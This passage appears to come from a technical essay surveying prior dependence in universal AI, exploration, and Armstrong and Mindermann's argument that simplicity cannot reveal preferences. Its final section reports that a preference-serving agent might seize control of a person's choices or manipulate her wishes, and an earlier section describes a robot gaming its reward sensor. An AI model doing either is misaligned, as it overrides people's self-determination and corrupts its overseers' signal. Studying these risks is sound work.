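Pareto optimality, an older standard, doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does. If a rival seems to beat a policy π, the two must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do and 0 forever otherwise.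 The rival does worse than π there. Since the class contains such an environment for every rival, no rival can do at least as well as π in every environment and better in one.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. Their conclusion is about what can be proved for all universal priors at once, so it leaves open how AIXI would behave with a prior that wasn't deliberately chosen to make it fail.

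### What survives

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows in any computable environment, whatever its universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* derives this from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem and adds that the agent's estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value. The agent in the corner, for example, correctly predicts that it will keep losing 1 point per step. The result, called on-policy convergence, does not cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

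AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter remark that no threat of hell can deter such an agent. When the dogmatic agent expects that obeying would mean announcing a wrong bit, it expects almost no reward for obeying at that step, so it will disobey for even a 1 per cent chance of a point. The first point it earns by disobeying refutes ν.

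Another exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in these if its patience grows without limit as it ages. Exploring such an environment thoroughly takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible part of the future the agent cares about. The growing patience is essential because, with a constant discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps always carry 99 per cent of the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a dogmatic prior can trap such an agent even in an ergodic environment.

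The same thesis proves that a Bayesian agent can stop exploring too early even without a dogmatic prior. In its example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while the other leads through a stretch of zero reward so long that any reward after it counts for almost nothing to the agent. If the agent kept going back to the second action, it would learn to expect almost nothing each time. But its belief in the true environment never falls below the prior weight w, and in that environment it could get 1/2 at every step, so its best option is always worth at least w/2. The agent must therefore eventually stop taking the second action for good. If the environment later changes so that this action leads to the highest reward, the agent never finds out.

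### Exploration and its dangers

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds exploration phases to a Bayesian agent. Under suitable discounting, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine.

Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that its expected shortfall tends to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the idea behind this. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, the rewards are lower than predicted, which is evidence against that environment. If it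 draws one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing that time. But it always has some chance of drawing the true environment, and the better rewards that follow are evidence against the pessimistic ones.

For the dogmatic agent with ε = 0.01, each draw has about a 1 per cent chance of being something other than ν. If most of those alternatives favour a different action, the agent will disobey after about a hundred draws. If ν is false, the agent will then discover this immediately.

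If ν is true, the agent correctly gave it a probability of 99 per cent but still walks into hell. It even satisfies the theorem there, because every policy now earns zero and the agent does as well as the best one. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to BayesExp, which has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Regret is a stricter standard because it counts all the reward the agent has lost since the start, compared with the best policy. Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time if the environment always allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, and they call that assumption unavoidable.

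*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the dogmatic prior as a real defect of AIXI and says that a good exploration method, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate it. That seems right when mistakes are reversible. When they are irreversible, the agent can't rely on exploration to correct a bad prior, because it needs a good prior to know which experiments to avoid.

Exploration can also waste a lot of time when nothing is dangerous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a row of levers in which the first pays slightly less than 1 and one of the others, unknown to the agent, pays exactly 1. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future enough keeps pulling the first lever. With a thousand other levers, Thompson sampling tries about five hundred worthless ones for a tiny improvement. Thompson sampling also did worse than the ordinary Bayesian agent in the grids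 of *AIXIjs*, partly because it kept walking to one guessed location and waiting there before considering another.

How an agent explores depends largely on what it is looking for. The same software includes agents that seek information instead of reward. One that tried to change its own beliefs as much as possible visited almost 99 per cent of a grid in 200 steps when it had separate beliefs about each square. Two others, which looked for observations to which they assigned low probability, stopped exploring when they found a source of random noise and kept watching it.

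Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, an agent with no model of the environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best possible value, provided that its hypotheses include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards. For a distance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their theorem allows one random choice in 10,000 steps. Random choices at that rate would eventually break the dogmatic agent's habit, but because they never stop, the agent will also eventually fall into any trap that a single wrong action can reach.

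### An agent that has to ask

These theorems concern beliefs about the environment. AIXI doesn't have to learn what counts as reward, because it observes its reward at every step. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) brings AIXI closer to a value learner by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories. Almost any function works if it is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to its value. But the agent knows its utility function from the start, and the paper has no results about dogmatic priors.

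Their work does show another gap between belief and action. Agents with the same beliefs can have different best actions, depending on how they interpret the probability that a universal prior leaves unassigned because some programs stop printing. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance each time of ending the hypothesis's predictions. The first step counts for 1/2, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for action 1. If it means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next, and the agent assumes the lowest possible reward of 1 from then on, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

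A value learner is vulnerable to dogmatic priors because it also has beliefs about the environment. To decide whether to ask someone a question, it has to predict what will happen if it does. Leike and Hutter note that their result applies to any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to the agent, if the designer can choose the weights freely. Their proof carries over to a value learner most directly when all the candidate utility functions share a worst possible outcome, because that outcome can then serve as the penalty in ν whatever the person wants.

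Much milder beliefs can have the same effect. An assistant that gives R₃ a probability of 70 per cent orders the commuter a taxi, which scores −2 under both R₁ and R₃. The umbrella would score −1 under R₁ and −2.5 under R₃, so if R₁ is true, she loses a point every morning. A single honest answer from her could tell the assistant which of the two is true. It would then choose the umbrella under R₁ and the taxi under R₃, for an expected score of 0.3 × −1 + 0.7 × −2 = −1.7, a gain of 0.3 points a morning over always ordering the taxi.

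Now suppose the assistant thinks she might be so annoyed by the question that she stops using it, which would leave her 2 points a morning worse off. If q is its probability for this, asking is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × 0.3 > q × 2

that is, if q is below about 13 per cent. An assistant that starts at 20 per cent never asks, so it never learns how she would have reacted, and q stays at 20 per cent. The wrong belief about her reaction protects the wrong belief about her wishes. More patience doesn't help, because the gain and the loss both last for as many mornings as the assistant cares about.

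The value learner is worse off than AIXI in one respect. Because of on-policy convergence, AIXI learns how much reward its policy earns, and a dogmatic AIXI abandons that policy when the reward gets low enough. The assistant doesn't see the commuter's reward. If it gives R₃ a probability of 60 per cent, it hands her the umbrella and expects a score of 0.4 × −1 + 0.6 × −2.5 = −1.9. The true score is −1 or −2.5, and the assistant never finds out which. It will correctly predict how often it rains and whether she gets wet, but not how well it is serving her.

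Thompson sampling doesn't solve this problem either. It works for AIXI because acting on a false hypothesis produces rewards that the agent can compare with its predictions. But if the assistant draws R₁ or R₃ and acts as if it were certain, it sees no reason to ask what she wants. It never asks, and alternates between umbrellas and taxis. An assistant that asked at random, as AIQI acts at random, would eventually learn what she wants, unless she stopped using it, as it feared.

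## Can a preference for simple explanations reveal what a person wants?

An assistant that asks the commuter what she wants still has to interpret her answer. She may be wrong about what she wants, or say what she thinks the assistant expects, and the assistant can allow for this only if it knows how her wishes lead to what she says and does. Designers who don't want to assume how they do could let the assistant look for the simplest explanation that fits her words and actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this will not work.

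### One behaviour, any reward

They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how she makes decisions, including her biases. To make the agent's task as easy as possible, they suppose that it already knows her policy π and can predict her every action. It only has to find the right pair among those with

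p(R) = π

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner could return π whatever reward it receives. In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour under R is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

A reward function therefore has no likelihood without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions.

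The agent could separate R₁ from R₃ by watching the commuter on days with a different chance of rain, but only because it knew how she chose. If an agent doesn't know how a person chooses, observing them in other environments may not help, because a planner can respond differently to each environment.

### At least half the worst loss

An agent that cannot rule out any reward function always risks a serious mistake. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for an agent whose reward signal may be false. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum signal in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any signal may be false, the robot cannot tell whether to trust the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes.

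The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for t steps. A policy that earns a total of g under R earns t − g under 1 − R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R. Then

loss under R = M − g

loss under 1 − R = (t − m) − (t − g) = g − m

The two losses add up to M − m, so the larger one is at least half of that. If the best policy earns 90 points and the worst earns 10, an agent that earns 50 loses 40 in either case. An agent that earns any other score loses more than 40 in one of the two cases.

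Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to a person's flawed behaviour instead of a flawed signal. Whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function fits everything the person does and makes the agent's regret at least half the maximum possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem and gives an example with two states, only one of which has any value. An agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value.

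Theorems like this, which show that no method can do well without assumptions, are called no-free-lunch theorems. They concern the worst case. A prior that made some reward functions much more probable than their mirror images would reduce the expected loss, and researchers usually get such a prior by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's new claim is that favouring simplicity doesn't help here.

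### Five explanations of a lunch

Suppose now that the short-sighted commuter in the lunch example never makes random mistakes. She eats at the restaurant if it is within three minutes' walk and at the kiosk otherwise. At least five pairs produce exactly this behaviour.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the best option within three minutes | 4 for the restaurant, 1 for the kiosk | Remind her of the restaurant |
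| Indifferent | Follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing what she does |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing what she does |
| Reversed | Takes the worst option within three minutes | −4 for the restaurant, −1 for the kiosk | Keep her away from both, especially the restaurant |

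Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each takes only a few more instructions than a program for the person's policy. The indifferent planner is the policy with an added input that it never uses. The greedy pair needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a planner that loops over the actions and keeps the best one. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added, and the reversed pair is the sensible pair with the same change.

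How many bits these instructions take depends on the programming language. Let F be any of the four conversions that turn a pair that fits her behaviour into its indifferent, greedy, anti-greedy or reversed counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language L c-reasonable if

K(F(p, R); L) ≤ K(p, R; L) + c

for every pair and every conversion, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program. A language is reasonable if this is true for some c that seems intuitively small.

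Converting the shortest pair that fits her behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so all three are within c bits of the minimum. Reversing a pair lengthens or shortens it by at most c bits, because reversing it again restores the original.

A language that gave the sensible pair the code 0 and every other pair a very long code would not be reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails for such a language. Even in an ordinary language, the constant c could be a problem. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, asked for an upper limit on c after reading an earlier draft. The number of pairs that could lie within c bits of the minimum grows exponentially with c, so if c is large, being one of them means little.

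### A thousand bits

Suppose the sensible pair is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so it favours each degenerate pair over the sensible one by a factor of at least

2^(1000 − c)

With c = 100, this is about 10²⁷¹. A few weeks of umbrella observations could overcome prior odds of a million to one, but here more observation cannot change the odds because every pair in the table gives each of her actions a probability of 1. The prior odds between the sensible pair and its reverse are at most 2^c in either direction. If the two minus signs take ten bits to encode, the sensible pair is about a thousand times as probable as the reversed one.

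The agent's actions depend on its decision rule as well as its beliefs. If it picks the most probable pair, it may settle on the indifferent one and have no reason to do anything. If it maximises the mean reward, it can ignore the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero. With only the five pairs in the table, the greedy reward then outweighs the anti-greedy one by a thousand to one, and the agent helps the commuter do exactly what she already does. She is no worse off than her short-sightedness already makes her, but the agent can never improve on her choices. If the anti-greedy pair were shorter than the greedy one in the agent's language, the agent would instead try to prevent everything she does.

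### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs allow the sensible pair to be the shortest of all. Perhaps the shortest program for the commuter's behaviour runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward, because her brain does something similar. The degenerate pairs would then consist of that program plus a few extra instructions, and the prior would favour the sensible pair. If her behaviour takes a million bits to describe, the 1,000 bits that reverse this conclusion are 0.1% of the total.

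The case against simplicity therefore also depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is not close to the minimum complexity. They offer three arguments for it.

Human irrationality is very complicated. In experiments on a bias called anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Descriptions of a sensible pair and of the policy both have to include the correct sizes of all such effects, because the effects show up in what people pay. A long description of the pair is no disadvantage if the policy's description is equally long, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that what matters is whether the pair needs information beyond the policy.

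They argue that it does, starting from the fact that people disagree about what is rational. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. Any particular sensible pair has to settle all these matters, and each yes-or-no choice adds one bit to its description.

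This is a good objection to a learner that picks one pair, but a weaker one to a learner that averages over pairs. If 100 such choices are open, each way of settling them has 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight than a pair that needed no choices, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so their combined weight is the same as that pair's. If these pairs mostly agree about what the person wants, the agent can act on what they have in common. The extra bits are a problem only when they are needed to distinguish sensible pairs from absurd ones.

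Another version of the argument starts from the fact that a sensible pair determines how far each of the commuter's choices falls short of the best one in every situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs the shortfall is always zero, and for the anti-greedy pair it is always one point a step. A program for the sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both her policy and a long, irregular list of her mistakes. If no short program can derive the list from the policy, the sensible pair needs a longer program than the other three. The same NIPS reviewer first called this assumption unjustified, then found the authors' explanation convincing. But if the shortest program for her behaviour already contains a sensible planner and reward, the list needs very few extra bits.

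Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. Economists' theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want, is often an acceptable approximation, but it implies that someone who misses an achievable goal never wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the failed search "indicative", though not a proof. It is weak evidence, because people can easily miss a short program that exists.

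Doubts about whether people have reward functions at all may support the conjecture better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that they do, because people have values they cannot measure on a common scale and preferences they construct as they go along. If people have no reward function, the shortest program for someone's behaviour probably has no part that corresponds to R, and dividing it into a planner and a reward would take extra bits. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a mathematical research programme on AI alignment, takes the opposite view. It argues that people often change an irrational habit once they learn about it, which suggests that the habit was a mistake rather than part of what they wanted. The conjecture seems plausible, but nobody has established it.

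### The comparison with physics

The same argument might seem to show that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics, which few people would accept. Physicists explain the history of the world by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, or start with an empty universe and have laws that list every event. Once the history is specified, either version takes few extra bits to describe.

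Simplicity can fail for values and still work in physics because people use the results differently. For a physicist who wants to predict events, it doesn't matter much which version is right, since all of them give the same predictions. A value learner keeps the reward from the pair, discards the planner and maximises the reward by its own methods. The two minus signs of the reversed pair cancel in every prediction about the commuter, but not once the agent keeps only one of them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction. People may treat someone as having beliefs and goals in order to predict them, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They may also do so to find out which preferences to satisfy.

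The comparison is closer for questions about what would have happened if things had been different, because an odd division between laws and initial conditions gives odd answers to such questions. But physicists can often set up new initial conditions and see what happens, whereas nobody can give the commuter a new reward function and watch how she plans. An experimenter could pay her to pursue some goal, but that assumes she wants the money.

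### Counting time as well as length

A brain has to work quickly, so perhaps the prior should favour explanations that are fast as well as short. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that account for speed. Levin complexity, or Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and KT, a stricter measure, adds the running time itself.

The greedy pair looks slow because its planner runs the policy once for every action. With five actions, this multiplies the running time by five. That adds only 2.3 bits to Kt, with logarithms to base 2, but it adds 4 million to KT if the policy takes a million steps to run. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the delay by giving the planner the program for the reward instead of the reward itself. The planner checks whether the program has the form "1 for following this policy" and, if so, runs the policy once and copies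 its answer.

The indifferent pair works without this trick because it only runs the policy once. Even if the best combination of speed and brevity is a sensible planner working on a sensible reward, the indifferent planner can run that same program internally with a reward of zero, so a preference for speed can't rule out the indifferent pair.

Limiting the length of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very short planner. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half. Such a pair is just as absurd, but its information is spread between planner and reward.

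### Looking inside and asking

The theorem assumes that the agent sees only behaviour, but there are other kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which beats almost any hand Bob could have, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think her hand will probably win, or she may want Bob to win so that she can flatter him, and think from his confidence that he probably will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

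Alice's decision procedure could show whether she is trying to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. An observer who could read the program would know which version she was using, but only if variables with names like "card estimate" mean what they seem to. Researchers who study a brain don't even have the names. They also have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as what Alice wants and which count as how she pursues it, and they can't settle that by observing the brain in more detail.

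Evolution could provide a prior over planners if human biases turned out to be efficient shortcuts in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this might work in theory but would be extremely difficult in practice. The approach would also assume that people want roughly what evolution favoured, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because talking is also behaviour. The policy already includes it, and each degenerate pair reproduces everything the commuter says. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* considers training an agent to recognise lies and self-deception from labelled examples, but the labels would also come from people, whose judgements may be just as unreliable. The commuter's answers can rule out the indifferent explanation only if the agent assumes they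 are somehow connected to what she wants.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong calls such assumptions normative, meaning that they favour one pair over another although both produce the same policy. An agent can apply a normative assumption either by changing its prior or by updating an extra time when it makes a certain observation. The two methods are equivalent in principle, but one may be much easier to compute. Armstrong regards these assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way of discovering a reward that exists independently of them.

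Its example is a man who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. This doesn't show which he prefers, because he may just like saying those words. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, it follows that he wanted the sword. But he could still be a man who wants to lie about this and always fails because he is perfectly irrational.

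A preference for simple explanations starts to help once he can influence which present he gets. Suppose he repeatedly tries to get the sword and says he is happy when he succeeds. The agent could then explain him as a failed liar only by using a planner that is rational about getting presents but irrational about talking. That planner is longer than one that is rational about both, so the prior now favours the sensible explanation.

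The assumption is too crude, because a man who thanks an elderly relative for a present may not mean it, and some people regret whatever they choose. A careful account of when regret is reliable would be long, and the post concedes that this length would undo much of what the preference for simple explanations achieved.

People seem to share many assumptions of this kind. *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* compares three situations in which someone offers more money for a product: after hearing a high random number, after the seller compliments them in private, and after the seller compliments them while the compliment and the sale are being broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same each time, so the classification depends on a view about what should matter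 to people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's wishes must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

### How much has to be assumed?

Working systems already contain normative assumptions. Shah and colleagues either gave their network known rewards or started it with a near-optimal planner, because it otherwise couldn't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative. Assuming near-optimality rules out the second explanation, since a person who minimises reward is far from optimal, but not a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the person does. That explanation is harder to express in their grids, where rewards are attached to places rather than moves.

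A simplicity prior can be used to choose among rewards if the planner is completely fixed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues that combines a Solomonoff prior over utility functions with one fixed behaviour model, in which the agent usually takes the best action and occasionally a random one. The method estimates how likely it is that an observed system is pursuing a goal rather than being "just a device". Fixing the behaviour model rules out the degenerate planners, but if that model is wrong, the method is exposed to all the resulting errors.

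*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well, and makes only the weaker assumption that their average regret approaches zero over time. An observer can then identify their preferred action in each state, but generally can't tell how they rank the others. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational instead, the observer can also limit the error in the inferred rewards, depending on how often the learner visits each state. According to the paper, this stronger assumption is unrealistic for people, since satisfying it would require perfect estimates of the value of each action.

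*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and proposes to infer goals from behaviour alone, without a separate planner. Its measure scores a utility function U roughly as follows:

score(U) = length of the shortest policy that serves U at least as well as the person does − length of U

This gives low scores to all the absurd explanations in the table. The greedy reward is about as long as the person's own policy, which is the only policy that fully serves it, so its score is close to zero. Any policy serves the indifferent reward, so its score is also about zero. The person serves the anti-greedy reward as badly as possible, so a one-line policy would do at least as well, and the score is negative. The reversed reward should also score badly if the person is good at getting what they want. But if a reward takes 1,000 bits to describe and matching the person's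 success at it takes a 10,000-bit policy, the score is 9,000.

The measure still assumes that people's goals are what their complicated behaviour serves well. A goal that someone pursues badly gets a low score, even if it matters more to them than anything else. The overview acknowledges that goals can presumably be inferred perfectly only from a perfect agent, which would not need help. It also conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal agent must be nearly equivalent. According to an added note, this is false as stated, although other versions might be true.

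### When the right pair is not enough

Suppose an agent has somehow found the sensible pair and is certain of it. On an ordinary day, the commuter goes to the kiosk and gets 1 point. If the agent took over her choice of lunch, she would get 4. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them.

An agent may also change what people want. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may now really want it, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement without changing their wishes. Both explanations fit the purchase. A sensible prior would give the first explanation a low probability, but the agent may still manipulate people if the new wish is very easy to satisfy.

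Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 50 points, while manipulating them is worth 100 if their new wishes count and 48 if only their old ones do. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that the new wishes count, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 48 = 50.6, so the agent prefers it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so it includes no penalty for manipulation.

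## How can dependence on the prior be measured and reduced?

Some dependence on the prior is unavoidable, because an agent cannot learn from observation the normative assumptions that connect what people do with what they want. But its designer can find out whether a somewhat different prior would have changed its conclusions or actions. If so, the designer can make the agent more cautious, give it a better-informed prior, or let it ask people what they want.

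### A range of answers

The obvious check is to repeat the inference with other priors, as the EMPATHIC researchers did with six. But a handful of priors can miss the one that would have changed the answer. In the 1980s the statistician James Berger championed a more systematic method called epsilon-contamination. The designer chooses a base prior π₀ and a number ε, the share of belief that might be badly misplaced, and considers every prior of the form

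π = (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

where q can be any distribution over the hypotheses. The highest posterior probability of a hypothesis comes from putting all of q on it, and the lowest from putting all of q on the rival that fits the evidence best.

Suppose the commuter's assistant starts with the base probabilities in the table below, and ε is 0.1. It then sees the commuter take her umbrella on nine of twelve grey mornings. These observations multiply the odds of R₁ and R₃ against R₂ by 3⁹ / 3³ = 729.

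| Hypothesis | Base prior | Range before the evidence | Range after twelve mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| R₂ | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| R₃ | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.49 to 0.67 |

The evidence has practically eliminated R₂, whatever the prior. But the range for R₃ has become wider, because with R₂ gone, the misplaced tenth of the prior is a larger share of the remaining belief. The top of the range, 0.672, is just above the two thirds at which the assistant should start ordering taxis, so the evidence from these mornings doesn't settle the choice between the umbrella and the taxi.

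The main argument for reporting results across a range of priors is that a single posterior doesn't show which conclusions came from the evidence. If every prior in the range leads to the same action, disagreement about the prior makes no practical difference. The calculation can also take little computation. A designer who has already sampled reward functions from one posterior can reweight them by the ratio of the new prior to the old, as long as the new prior doesn't give much weight to reward functions that are rare in the sample.

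The weakness of this method is that the range depends on what q may include. Suppose q put all its probability on a hypothesis that predicted with certainty which nine mornings she would take the umbrella. R₁ gives that sequence a probability of only 0.0012, so R₁ and R₃ together would keep about half a per cent of the posterior. Owhadi and colleagues exploited this weakness in their brittleness results. To avoid it, statisticians often restrict q, for example to distributions with a single peak in the same place as the base prior's. Both that restriction and the value of ε are judgements about the prior.

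A strict Bayesian would also say that a designer who can't decide between several priors should average them into one instead of keeping a range. This is good advice if the designer knows how much weight each prior deserves. Otherwise, the designer has to guess the weights, and the averaged prior hides how much the agent's conclusions depend on that guess.

### Keeping every prior that the data cannot correct

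The econometricians Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed a method for cases where data determine only part of the answer. They use a single prior for the part the data can correct. For the rest, they keep every possible prior and report all the resulting answers together.

If neither cost can exceed 10 points, the data from the commuter's grey mornings are consistent with any carrying cost between 0 and 2.5 points. The two design teams with different priors each gave a single mean, but Giacomini and Kitagawa's method would report that the mean could be anywhere in that range. Its 95 per cent region approaches the same range as data accumulate, so it doesn't exclude R₃, whereas the first team's central interval did.

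The method also measures how much a single prior narrows the answer beyond what her behaviour supports, by comparing the width of the ordinary 95 per cent interval with that of the robust one. The first team's interval is 2.375 points wide, so its prior has narrowed the answer by 5 per cent. The second team's shortest interval runs from 0.56 to 2.5, so its prior has narrowed the answer by 22 per cent.

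However, the limit of 10 points is also a prior belief. If the teams raise it to 20, the carrying cost can be as high as 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 = 5.5 points. Without a limit, the interval has no upper end. When the agent keeps a set of priors, its conclusion no longer depends on how belief is spread within the limits, but it still depends on the limits.

### What caution buys

An agent with a range of beliefs still needs a rule for choosing an action, and two cautious rules can recommend different actions. An agent that maximises its worst score orders the taxi, which always scores −2, because the umbrella would score −2.5 under R₃. An agent that minimises its worst regret hands over the umbrella, because the umbrella is at most half a point worse than the taxi, while the taxi can be a whole point worse than the umbrella. Neither rule needs a probability for R₃.

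Risk measures from finance still use the probabilities but concentrate on bad outcomes. Value at risk at the 95 per cent level is, roughly, the loss that the agent is 95 per cent sure not to exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Suppose the assistant is 96 per cent sure of R₃. The taxi's value at risk, measured as regret, is then zero, because the 4 per cent chance of R₁ lies beyond the cut-off. Its conditional value at risk is 0.04 × 1 / 0.05 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the umbrella. An agent that minimises conditional value at risk therefore hands over the umbrella, although it expects this to leave her 0.44 points a morning worse off than the taxi would.

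In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum made value at risk a practical test of a learned policy. They sampled reward functions from the posterior and calculated how much the policy would lose under each, compared with the best policy for that reward function. They then sorted the losses and picked a high one, allowing for the limited number of samples.

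They tried this on 200 random grids of 81 cells. The 95 per cent bound on loss averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and the true loss was below the bound in 98 per cent of cases. An older guarantee that doesn't use a posterior gave bounds of 142.6 after one demonstration and 47.5 after nine. Those bounds are useless because rewards were scaled so that no policy could lose more than 10. The older method would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new method's bound after one.

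Their driving experiment shows why pure worst-case reasoning can be a poor substitute for a prior. The learner saw 100 moves by a driver who avoided collisions and changed lanes at random, then had to rate three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from value at risk | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
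| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound rates the safe driver below the one who aims at other cars. The bound allows for any reward function, including one that depends only on lanes, and the safe driver's use of lanes differed most from the demonstration. Such a reward function is improbable under the posterior because it would not explain why the demonstrator kept avoiding cars.

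The bound's reliability depends on the accuracy of the posterior. When the demonstrator moved at random a fifth of the time and the learner assumed nearly perfect choices, the bound often fell below the true loss. A confident prior, which Brown and Niekum did not test, would also weaken the protection. If the commuter's assistant gave R₁ a probability of 0.1 per cent, the taxi's conditional value at risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.02, and the cautious agent would behave like an agent without the cautious rule. Guarding against an overconfident prior requires a set of priors as well as a cautious rule.

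### A prior learned from other tasks

Caution makes a doubtful prior less dangerous but adds no information about the person, which data on what people wanted in other situations might do. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) gave an early example in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward function is a neural network that takes images as input. They look for starting parameters that need only a few small corrections, based on a few demonstrations, to produce a reward function that also explains demonstrations the network has not seen. Stopping after a few corrections keeps the parameters near their starting values, much as a Gaussian prior centred there would. The equivalence is exact only in simple cases and rough for a deep network.

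They trained on 1,004 household tasks in simulated homes and tested on new ones, with five demonstrations each. The table shows how often the best policy for the inferred reward succeeded.

| Starting point | Fetching, known houses | Navigation, known houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary training on earlier tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
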